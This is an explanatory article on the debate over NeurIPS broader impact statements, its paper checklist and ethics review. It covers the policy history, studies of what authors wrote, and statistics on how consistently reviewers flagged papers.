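# Criticism and debate over NeurIPS ethics review and impact statements

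## What does NeurIPS ask of authors, and who can reject a paper on ethical grounds?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest annual meetings in machine learning. In 2020 its organizers began requiring every submission to discuss the work's possible good and bad effects on society. They also set up a separate ethics review for papers that raised concerns. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that the new policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", while Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, called it a step in the right direction, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020).

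The policy contained two rules from the start, though much of the argument since then has treated it as one. The organizers of a workshop at the 2020 conference pointed out the distinction in NeurIPS's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. Authors had to write a broader impact statement, a section on the possible social consequences of their work. Separately, reviewers had to look for ethical problems in the submission itself, and those problems could lead to rejection.

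### How a paper gets in

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the current procedure. Authors submit a finished, anonymized paper with at most nine pages before the references. Technical reviewers, who are researchers in the field and also anonymous, judge its scientific quality and score it from 1 to 6. The authors then respond to the criticisms, and an area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, leads the discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs check that the area chairs apply similar standards, and the program chairs run the track and make the final decisions. Papers on datasets and evaluation methods have had a separate track since 2021, first called Datasets and Benchmarks and now Evaluations and Datasets.

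In machine learning, a conference paper counts as a full publication, much as a journal article does in other sciences. The NeurIPS main track accepted about a quarter of its 9,122 submissions in 2021, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). In Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, the computer scientist Brent Hecht argued that because publications directly affect researchers' careers, changing what papers must contain could change what people choose to work on.

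### The proposal behind the statement

Hecht had helped start the debate with *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), an essay first published as a blog post in 2018. The essay argued that computer scientists describe their work almost entirely by its benefits. For example, a researcher who automates part of someone's job writes about sparing people tedious tasks but doesn't mention the people who hold the job. The essay compared this to a medical literature that reported what treatments cure and never mentioned side effects.

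To remedy this, Hecht and his coauthors proposed a small change to peer review. Reviewers should insist that papers consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support the discussion with citations. They suggested media coverage as a first test of what is "reasonable". If the press had reported widely on a harm relevant to the paper, its authors should address it.

Hecht and colleagues thought a conference should publish a paper even if its reviewers and authors agree that it will do more harm than good, after allowing for future research and policy that might reduce the harm. They thought expected harm should instead count against grant proposals, because taxpayers need not fund work that hurts them, and that a record of harmful projects should count against researchers in hiring and promotion.

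The essay also anticipated the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. It replied that authors already predict the good uses, and that some harms, such as the effect of driverless cars on jobs, are obvious years ahead. It expected some authors to paste in stock paragraphs, but argued that even those would be an improvement, because papers almost never mentioned harm.

### Two rules in one call for papers

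Both rules appeared in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020). The first, listed among changes to the reviewing process, required authors to state their work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to cover both positive and negative outcomes.

NeurIPS (2020) filled in the details in its FAQ for authors, which also sent them to Hecht's essay for guidance:

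- The statement had to be in the version that reviewers saw, and again in the final version. It did not count towards the eight-page limit.
- Authors of very theoretical work, or of work too general to have a particular application in view, could write that the discussion was "not applicable".
- Reviewers would check whether the statement was adequate, but they could not reject a paper solely because of it.

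In the second rule, which appeared in the paragraph on evaluation criteria, the program chairs reserved the power to reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Their examples were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury.

NeurIPS would not reject a paper only for a poor impact statement, so it was more lenient than Hecht's proposal on disclosure. But it was stricter about harm, because Hecht and his coauthors would have published even papers that everyone expected to be harmful.

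The two rules were easy to confuse, but the review form covered them in separate questions. In NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), question 11 asked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work in writing. Question 12, the ethics flag, asked whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, and repeated the call's wording about bias and harm. Flagged papers could be sent to ethics reviewers, people with expertise in both ethics and machine learning whom the organizers recruited to comment on such cases. Under the guidelines, technical reviewers were to keep their scores independent of any concern they flagged.

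The organizers' early explanations added to the confusion. In February 2020 Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, but the later FAQ required them at submission. Littman also said that a flagged paper could be accepted only with a "positive assessment" from the ethics reviewers, which sounds like a veto. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organizers' later account, in which the ethics reviewers assessed the flagged papers, but technical reviewers, area chairs and program chairs all took part before any rejection.

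Outside readers tended to notice the impact statement and overlook the power to reject papers on ethical grounds. Ofer (2020) quoted both passages of the call in a LessWrong post, but its title, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, referred only to the statement, and none of the five comments mentioned rejection. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, mistakenly wrote that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The 2020 call already allowed this, and the program chairs rejected four papers on those grounds that year.

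### From statement to checklist to code

The required statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, replaced it with a list of questions on responsible research, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist covers reproducibility, limitations and research ethics as well as social impact, and authors answer each question with yes, no or "n/a". A "no" was not in itself a ground for rejection. Authors could discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but this counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Reviewers were to reward authors for being open about harms.

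Ethics review continued as a separate process. The 2021 chairs said that ethics reviewers could not reject a paper on ethical grounds but that the program chairs could, "in extreme cases".

In 2020, authors had trouble finding out what counted as an ethical problem because the organizers gave guidelines to the ethics reviewers but published none. *The Ethics Board* (January 2021) said it was unclear what criteria lay behind the 2020 rejections, and a commenter asked whether the criteria were transparent at all. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged this gap in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* and filled it with a public document. A committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars wrote the document in two parts, one on the social effects of research and one on research practice, such as the handling of personal data.

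A provisional Code of Ethics followed in 2022, and NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) date the adoption of the full code to April 2023. The code contains few outright bans. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and prohibits work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Crowdworkers must earn at least the local minimum wage, and authors should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticize the data. The code asks researchers to "consider" or communicate the risk of most social harms, including discrimination, security problems and environmental damage.

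The 2026 rules keep this structure. Every submission must include the checklist, in which Questions 9 and 10 are the most relevant here. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated reproducibility checks, includes a completed copy with the official guidance. Question 9 asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the Code of Ethics. Authors who answer "no" should explain the special circumstances, and "N/A" means that they have not read the code. Question 10 asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors who answer "no" or "N/A" should explain why the work has no such impact or why the paper doesn't discuss it. The guidance limits how remote an impact authors need to consider. For example, a paper that improves image generators should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic method for training neural networks need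 not point out that it could help someone build a deepfake generator faster.

Authors do not have to write a section titled "broader impacts", and ethics reviewers still cannot reject papers. Under the written rules, at least, failing to discuss harm is nonetheless riskier for authors now than in 2020, when the statement was required but reviewers had to keep ethics out of the score. On the current review form in the NeurIPS handbook, a paper can earn one of the two highest scores only if it has "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and such considerations are among the examples of what merits the lowest score. A note to the form also treats failure to discuss dual use, meaning harmful applications of a method with legitimate ones, as a clear ethical flaw. Those handling the paper may ask for a revision, or may reject it and encourage the authors to submit elsewhere, as they would with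 other fixable faults.

### A face-recognition paper in 2026

Joe Redmon, who helped create the object-detection system YOLO and then gave up computer vision research over its dangers, said in 2020 that almost no face-recognition work would be published if researchers took its wider impact seriously. The NeurIPS code does not rule out such work, but it tells researchers to consult local law before they collect bulk surveillance data, and states that surveillance should not be used to predict traits such as race or sexuality.

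Suppose a team submits a method for recognizing the same person in photographs taken years apart. They trained it on pictures from the web, including a collection that its creators have since withdrawn. Unaware of the withdrawal, they answer "yes" to question 9 on the checklist. They also answer "yes" to question 10, pointing to a paragraph on false matches in police work. A later question is about approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the university or hospital committee that approves research on human subjects before it begins. They mark it "N/A" because they had no direct contact with anyone.

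In June a technical reviewer likes the method but recognizes the name of the withdrawn collection and wonders whether anyone in the pictures consented. If she were certain of a serious violation, she could tick a box for a clear major concern and take it straight to the area chair. She isn't, so she flags the paper for expert advice under two of the form's eight headings, "Data privacy, copyright, and consent" and "Human rights (including surveillance)". According to the form, she should not also lower her score while the ethics review is pending, and a flag signals a problem that would mean rejection if it proved real. The ethics review chairs, however, call the process neither disciplinary nor punitive.

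The main ethics review period ran from 6 to 20 July, and each ethics reviewer had up to five papers, according to the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers. The ethics reviewers on this paper recommend that the team drop the withdrawn collection, repeat the experiments on data with clear permissions, and say more about surveillance.

The authors see these comments, without the reviewers' names, alongside the technical reviews in late July. They can reply with up to 10,000 characters for each review and can report new results, but they cannot upload a revised paper. So they rerun the main experiment on another dataset, give the numbers, and promise to change the text. They then discuss the paper with the reviewers and area chair, but are excluded from the final round of discussion.

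The area chair treats the ethics reviews as advice and weighs them alongside everything else. If the science is good and the reply is convincing, the paper will probably be accepted, with an expectation that the authors will keep their promises. If the chairs want more than a promise, they could follow the precedent of 2020 and 2021, when some papers were accepted on the condition that specified changes were made. Liu and colleagues noted that in 2021, these conditional acceptances were the only cases in which anyone verified, before acceptance, that authors had followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations.

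The program chairs decide whether to reject a paper on ethical grounds. Had the team insisted on keeping the withdrawn photographs, or built the system to infer people's ethnicity from street cameras, the chairs could have rejected the paper however strong its results. NeurIPS reserves such rejections for rare and gross violations of the code, and reports that in past cases the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. Authors learned the decisions on 24 September. The conference can also investigate a breach of the code after publication and revoke a paper's published status. Otherwise, an accepted paper carries no public label showing that it was flagged, and its authors decide whether anyone else can read the ethics reviews.

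## Are impact statements box-ticking, and can researchers foresee the effects of their work?

The face-recognition team could answer the checklist question about social impact by pointing to a paragraph on false matches in police work. Critics make two complaints about such paragraphs. The first is that authors gain nothing by describing the harm their work could do, so they write as little as they can. The second is that even authors who try in good faith can't predict how people will use a method years later, let alone a theorem. Better incentives might make authors more candid, but wouldn't make them better at predicting how their work will be used.

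### How authors went about it

The earliest evidence on motive is a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. It covered 50 people, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The respondents volunteered through email lists, Slack channels and social media, so they may have had stronger views than the average author.

Most respondents who had submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three quarters believed it had no effect on the review, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another complained of "one more burden" on overworked researchers, and a third expected the statements to become "pro forma" once authors could borrow from earlier papers. But some supporters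 of the requirement valued it because it made them stop and think.

Almost half of the submitters said the statement wasn't challenging to prepare, which seems inconsistent with the complaint about workload. But NeurIPS received over 9,400 full submissions in 2020, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, so an hour on each statement would add up to between four and five years of one person's full-time work. Whether that is too much depends on how useful the statements are.

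### What the statements contained

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. They read every statement of 60 words or fewer and counted 185 papers, or 10% of the total, whose authors had in effect opted out. The rate was 25% in theory, 24% in optimization and 2% in applied work. Even in theory, where authors were free to opt out, three quarters of the papers included at least an attempt at a statement.

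The impact statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", leaving out negated uses, and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative terms per statement.

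These measures are crude, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge of the word counts. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals probably means it as a benefit, but may use no words from the positive list. "Negative" is also a technical term in machine learning, as in "false negative". Length is no better as a guide to quality, because one sentence that names a real danger is more useful than a page of generalities. The sample statement NeurIPS had pointed authors to was only 191 words long. The counts do suggest that the statements emphasised benefits, but 80% contained at least one negative term.

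In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted the contents of 300 randomly chosen statements by theme. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19% and employment in 6%. Authors were often vague. Some named a field that their work might affect without explaining how, and some used "bias" without making clear whether they meant discrimination or a statistical error. Others mentioned only benefits, or added a single caveat at the end. In one paper on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the authors ended by saying that any such method might find military uses and that theirs was "no exception".

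Nanayakkara and colleagues didn't count how often authors left out harm, so their study can't show how common this was. It also contains evidence for the requirement. An earlier analysis of influential machine learning papers found that their authors almost never discussed benefits or harms to society. In the 2020 statements, 64% of authors indicated who might be affected, even if they only named an industry. Hecht and colleagues had predicted something like this when they argued that even stock paragraphs would be better than saying nothing.

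In 2021 the organizers asked specifically about negative impacts. Liu and colleagues read 231 statements from that year and found that authors tended to attribute the danger to things outside their own work. In 14% of the statements they pointed to malicious users, and in 18% they warned against using the method in the wrong setting. Some argued that their paper shared the problems of its subfield but added no new ones. Others told practitioners to take "care" but gave little advice on how. In 11% of the statements, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in only 2% they had put one into practice.

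The ethics reviewers also mostly asked for more text. Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing something in 6%. One reviewer told a team that they did not have to "fix" the problems, but should be able to explain how these affected their view of the model's value. These reviews may be milder than average, because the reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, remained private.

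### Pressure to say little

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues gave several reasons to expect superficial statements. Researchers work to tight deadlines, and time spent on experiments improves a paper's chances of acceptance more than time spent on its social effects. Companies may prefer their staff to play down risks that threaten sales or invite lawsuits. Researchers can also satisfy the requirement by discussing only minor risks that wouldn't embarrass anyone.

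A recent study of AI music research fits this account. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looked first at ISMIR, a music information retrieval conference that offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of the 133 papers from 2024 had an ethics statement, and 29 of these discussed ethical implications. Six of the other eight only reported IRB approval. Copyright infringement was the most common harm, mentioned in 13 of the 29.

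Barnett and colleagues then examined 25 prominent papers on AI music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the papers had an ethics statement, but possible copyright infringement came up in only two. In a paper on a system called Moûsai, for example, the researchers disclosed taking roughly 50,000 songs from Spotify and used the ethics statement to defend this as legal. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the risk. The numbers are small, and the two groups of papers differ in more than their authors' employers, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

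Making statements compulsory doesn't by itself make them thoughtful. At NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had the required ethics statement, but many authors wrote one paragraph that closely followed the wording of the guidelines. The guidelines may partly explain this, since they covered funding, conflicts of interest and consent but didn't explicitly mention effects on society, and many authors addressed only the listed topics.

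### Predicting an outcome and naming a danger

The objection that researchers cannot foresee the effects of their work would hold even if every author were candid. Prunkl and colleagues accept much of it. The same machine learning technique can serve many purposes, and even social scientists and ethicists who specialize in anticipating the effects of technology find it hard. Computer scientists usually have no training in doing so. Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement to asking ethicists to add a statement on whether their idea of fairness is feasible to compute.

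Timing is also a problem, as the technology scholar David Collingridge described in the 1980s. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A conference paper comes early in the development of a technology but late in the research project, when the experiments are over. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought that most authors had written their 2020 statements late in the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was already under way.

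Prunkl and colleagues also describe a trial in which Owen and Goldberg asked nanoscience researchers applying for a British grant to list any environmental, health or societal risks their projects might pose. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most discussed smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which suggests that a lack of help is at least part of the difficulty.

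Boyarskaya and colleagues put some of the blame on researchers' assumptions. They read 35 preprints of papers accepted in 2020 and found what they called "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Some authors took "harm" to mean war or mass disaster and overlooked harm to individuals. Some attributed bad intentions only to users and never to developers, or treated theory as exempt from questions about harm. Thirty-five preprints are too few to show how widespread these assumptions were, but these assumptions have little to do with the future being unknowable. An author can correct them by asking who else the system affects, including people who never use it.

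The forecasting objection is strongest when authors are asked to predict outcomes, such as who will adopt a method, how often they will misuse it and whether the harm will outweigh the good. It is weaker when they are asked to name a plausible misuse, because they then need only see what the method makes possible. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers are well placed to do this because they know the technical limits of their own work.

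A 2021 theory paper by Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka presents an algorithm that can reconstruct a simple neural network just by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. The result is plainly connected to model extraction, a known attack that copies a model through queries, though nobody could have forecast whether a thief would ever use the algorithm to copy a company's private model. In a response to their ethics reviewers, quoted by Liu and colleagues, the three researchers agreed that the dangers "are very real" and promised to discuss them in the final version.

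Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of general-purpose sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is favorable or unfavorable. Developers built them to assess product reviews, and other people later used such classifiers to predict suicidal intent. The developers could hardly have predicted that use, but they could have written that a classifier tested on product reviews may fail on other kinds of text, and that such a failure would matter most where someone's safety depended on the answer.

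Some theoretical results are so general that any misuse an author names will be arbitrary, and the current NeurIPS guidance allows for this by excusing authors from discussing remote impacts. Theorists disagree about whether their work has consequences to discuss. In the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, 9% of statements gave the theoretical nature of the work as a reason to expect no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Another 10% also called the work theoretical but went on to discuss indirect or possible effects. Commenting on a "very 'upstream'" paper, one ethics reviewer in the study by Liu and colleagues conceded that social concerns arise more naturally in applied work but still asked for some discussion of possible applications.

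### Guides, checklists and a ready-made sentence

If authors mainly lack help, guidance should improve the statements. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents said examples would have helped them most. Two unofficial guides appeared in 2020, and NeurIPS linked to both. In one, Hecht advised authors to start on the statement early, while they could still adapt the project. The other, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, contained guiding questions and several sample statements. Prunkl and colleagues warned that authors write poor statements when they have too little guidance but may copy it out when they have too much. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors had closely followed the four bullet points in the NeurIPS template.

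The 2021 program chairs intended their checklist to address these difficulties while placing "minimal burden on authors". They put the questions in the paper template so that authors would see them early. But Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that, under the new page limit, any discussion of harm competed for space with everything else authors wanted to say.

Once the separate statement became optional, most authors stopped writing one. Liu and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found that 33% still discussed it, whereas 90% of the 2020 papers had at least attempted to. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, although a check of a dozen papers without those phrases found none. The page limit probably doesn't explain the drop, because the share was only 28% at ISMIR, where the extra page didn't count toward the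 limit. It seems that most authors in both fields write about social impact only if they must, which supports the complaint about motive.

Authors treat the checklist question on social impact very differently. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), a theoretical paper about a family of generative models, answered "yes" to having discussed both positive and negative impacts, then explained that such theoretical work raised no concerns. *ModHiFi* (2025), on finding the parts of a network that matter most to its predictions, answered "no" because the research was foundational and not tied to any application. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, also answered "no". It mentioned that its method could reduce p-hacking, the practice of reworking an analysis until the result looks significant,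 but it did not address negative impacts and gave no reason. Three papers can't show what is typical, but in these, readers learned no more about possible harm from the "yes" than from the "no" answers.

Barnett and colleagues call the format a "long and tedious checklist" that a paper's readers never see and that leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. They want conferences to require a separate page for the statement, provide good examples, and perhaps collect it a week before the paper is due so that authors can't leave it until last.

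The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's main conferences, instead requires an impact statement but gives authors who have little to say a ready-made sentence, which states that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The sentence is still in the 2026 rules. ICML's call for papers allows authors to use it verbatim where the implications are well established, but warns them that it will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. ICML's *Research Ethics* also concedes that authors need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

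This arrangement spares theorists from inventing far-fetched harms and largely resolves the complaint about burden. But a reader can't tell from the stock sentence whether the authors considered the question and found nothing, or never considered it.

### Citing the critics instead

Jessica Hullman, a coauthor of both the 2020 and the 2021 studies of what authors wrote, thought that conferences were asking for the wrong kind of writing. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Hullman, 2024), she proposed that authors discuss social effects in the related-work section, where they already compare their paper with earlier research. They would cite existing critical work and add their own thoughts only where they saw a gap. This would let researchers use a skill they already have instead of writing what she called "a free-form brainstorm".

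Hullman's proposal addresses both complaints. Scholars who write critically about a technology have less reason to play down its harms than the people who build it, and more training in finding them. Authors also know what to expect from reviewers if they fail to cite relevant work, and they often write the related-work section early. Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on harm before anyone deploys their work. Hullman partly agreed, but thought it contradictory to say that seeing the consequences takes careful reflection and also expect people who have never considered them to describe them well.

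A commenter on the post predicted that compulsory citations would lead to "citation manufacturing and logrolling at scale". Authors racing to meet the deadline would cite any critical paper they could find, even a bad one, and for new research there might be none. Critics would hurry to publish the standard critique of each popular method, and later authors would copy the reference without reading it. The commenter argued that empty statements only wasted time, whereas compulsory citations would reward bad scholarship. Hullman was less pessimistic because she assumed that authors of low-risk work could still decline to discuss impacts. Neither had evidence about how authors would behave under such a rule.

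The same commenter asked what evidence there was that impact statements had ever done more than pad out papers, and suggested a randomized trial in which NeurIPS would excuse half of its papers from the requirement and check a year later whether their effects on society were any worse. Such a trial would measure consequences, which studies of the statements' wording cannot do. But it would be hard to run, because few papers cause visible harm within a year and harm is difficult to trace to a single paper. Researchers could more easily measure whether the requirement led authors to change their data, release plans or next project. Hullman, replying to another reader, proposed a smaller experiment to test whether writing impact statements as part of related work makes them better and easier to write.

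## Do ethics reviewers agree, and how much work does the process create?

Much of the evidence that NeurIPS ethics review is inconsistent comes from the organizers. A paper normally reaches the ethics reviewers only if a technical reviewer or area chair flags it, and in 2021 they flagged 265 of 9,122 main-track submissions (2.9%). Bengio and colleagues, who ran that year's process, found that only one reviewer had flagged the paper in all but eight of these cases (97%). A single flag is enough to start an ethics review, so some of the other reviewers may have seen the same problem and not bothered to flag it, while others presumably saw no problem.

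The same thing happens at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another major conference in the field. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) read the full review histories of 25 flagged ICLR papers for *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. In most cases, one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern and the rest discussed technical matters. The 25 papers were chosen for variety, so they can't reliably show how often this happens.

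### The same papers, two committees

In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs also tested flags more directly by giving about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, to see how much the outcome depended on who reviewed a paper. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees reached different acceptance decisions on 23% of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again.

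Bengio and colleagues reported the ethics flags for 882 of these duplicated papers. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but they flagged both copies of only three papers.

Three shared flags are more than chance would predict. If the second set of committees had picked its 22 papers at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.6 of a paper (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and an overlap of three or more would occur only about 2% of the time. So the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Still, 39 of the 42 flagged papers were flagged by just one of their two committees. A paper flagged by one committee had roughly a 13% chance of being flagged by the other, whereas a paper accepted by one had about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

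Rare events are harder to agree on than common ones, and one more shared paper would have changed the 13% noticeably. But the figure would have to be very far off for the true agreement to be good. For most of the 42 papers, whether an ethics reviewer saw them depended on which committee they were assigned to.

### When two ethics reviewers read one paper

The ethics reviewers agreed more often than the people who sent them papers. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews. For 61% of these, at least one ethics reviewer ticked a box saying that the paper had no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer disagreed. Multiplying these figures out gives three groups:

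| Outcome | Share of papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Both ethics reviewers cleared the paper | 35% | 71 |
| One cleared it and the other did not | 26% | 52 |
| Neither cleared it | 39% | 79 |

The pairs therefore agreed about 74% of the time. Ethics reviewers cleared papers in a little under half of their reviews, so pairs ticking the box at random at that rate would have agreed only about 50% of the time. The 26% disagreement rate is close to the 23% rate for acceptance decisions, although the acceptance figure compares whole committees rather than individual reviewers.

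Two reviewers who both found a problem may have found different ones, such as missing consent for one and possible misuse for the other. The figures also cover only flagged papers, so they don't show how ethics reviewers would have judged the 97% of submissions that nobody flagged.

The ethics reviewers agreed less on whether authors had dealt with a problem. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. In 43% of those cases the other reviewer thought they had done so adequately, so the two disagreed on about 35% of all the papers. This measure is less trustworthy than the first because some of the answers contradict each other. If both reviewers found no ethical issue in 35% of papers, and at least one reported an unacknowledged issue in 82%, then at least 17% of papers must fall into both groups. Some reviewers may have thought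 the second box was about whether the paper discussed social impact at all.

Some of the disagreement was probably about principle. In the public reviews that Liu and colleagues studied, ethics reviewers took different views of problems common to a whole subfield. One thought that malicious use of an image generator was not unique to the paper and shouldn't prevent its acceptance. Another wrote that responsibility for an ethically doubtful but established dataset "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". A third was unimpressed when authors defended a method that needed a lot of data by saying that every other approach did too. These comments concern different papers, but reviewers with such different views could easily disagree about the same one.

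The 2022 ethics review chairs ran into similar disputes over whether researchers may train models on data downloaded from public repositories, and how far a conference should enforce copyright (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). Reviewers also asked how to apply one standard to authors from countries with different laws and research ethics rules. Better instructions would settle some of these questions, but the conference would have to take a side to write them.

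### Wrong flags and missed papers

The best available estimate of the share of 2021 flags that were mistaken is 35%, the proportion of papers that both ethics reviewers cleared. Bengio and colleagues found that some technical reviewers had flagged papers they didn't like, for instance because the results were poorly presented. Others flagged suspected plagiarism, which was a matter for the program chairs. The organizers had caused this confusion by listing plagiarism on the review form as an example of an ethical issue. Reviewers flagged 47 papers under research integrity, the category that included plagiarism. Two of the ethics reviewers quoted by Liu and colleagues protested that plagiarism was outside their job.

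In 2022, 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no area of concern marked, and the form gave technical reviewers no room to write a reason. The ethics chairs checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. At least 103 of the 419 flagged papers, about a quarter, therefore had no apparent issue, but Luccioni and colleagues don't give a similar count for the other 304. In the Datasets and Benchmarks track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. The other 31 had confirmed issues, which were minor in only two papers.

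Papers that reviewers should have flagged but didn't are harder to count. Late in the 2021 review period, the program chairs searched submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn on ethical grounds, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that reviewers had missed. In the face-recognition example, the team's technical reviewer happened to recognize the withdrawn dataset, but a reviewer who didn't know its history would probably have let it pass.

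The 2022 chairs repeated the keyword search and published a list of withdrawn datasets for authors and reviewers to consult. A keyword search works well for problems with a specific name, but it won't reveal that a team underpaid its crowdworkers if the paper doesn't mention it.

### Are flags becoming more common?

NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers across both tracks in 2023 (3.77% of submissions), compared with 474 (4.37%) the year before. The ethics review chairs interpreted the falling rate, especially for datasets, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

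The evidence for this is weak. The 2022 figures in that post don't match those published in 2022:

| | Main track | Datasets and Benchmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published in 2022 | 419 | 81 | 500 |
| 2022, as published in 2023 | 362 | 112 | 474 |
| 2023 | 395 | 107 | 502 |

Neither post explains the difference, though the later one calls its statistics preliminary. The number of flagged main-track papers rose or fell in 2023 depending on which count is right. The rate fell in both tracks on either count, but from 2023 main-track reviewers also had to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. By the later post's count, 80 of the 362 main-track flags in 2022 had named none, so the new rule could have lowered the rate by discouraging such flags, even if the research had not changed.

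The same post breaks down the 395 main-track papers by area, and a paper could count under several. Discrimination, bias or fairness came first with 122 papers, followed by privacy and security (91), inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms (83) and inappropriate applications (76). Research integrity still accounted for 63, two years after the organizers had called the plagiarism mistake easy to fix. The post's percentages are unreliable because they divide the 2023 counts by the 2022 total of 362. Bias concerns, for example, appeared in 31% of flagged papers, not 34%. The 122 papers with bias concerns are still far more than the 47 in 2022, although some of the increase must come from reviewers having to name an area.

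The decline ended by 2024, when 958 of 17,491 submissions were flagged, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2024). That rate, 5.48%, was the highest in any of these years. These are the latest counts the conference has published. There are none in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), its *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), or the 2026 call for ethics reviewers. The two tracks received 23,570 submissions in 2025, so there would be nearly 1,300 flags at the 2024 rate. At ICLR, where reviews are public, Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

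### Who is qualified to judge?

Ethics flags may be erratic because the reviewers who raise them lack training in research ethics. In Matthew Hutson's New Yorker article *Who Should Stop Unethical AI?* (2021), Katie Shilton said that a great many computer scientists have had no such training, though she thought technical reviewers were well placed in some respects to spot problems because they know the work closely. Shilton, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, chaired a research ethics committee that advises conferences on human-computer interaction. She also thought it much harder to say that a line of research shouldn't exist than to point out that someone is doing research wrongly.

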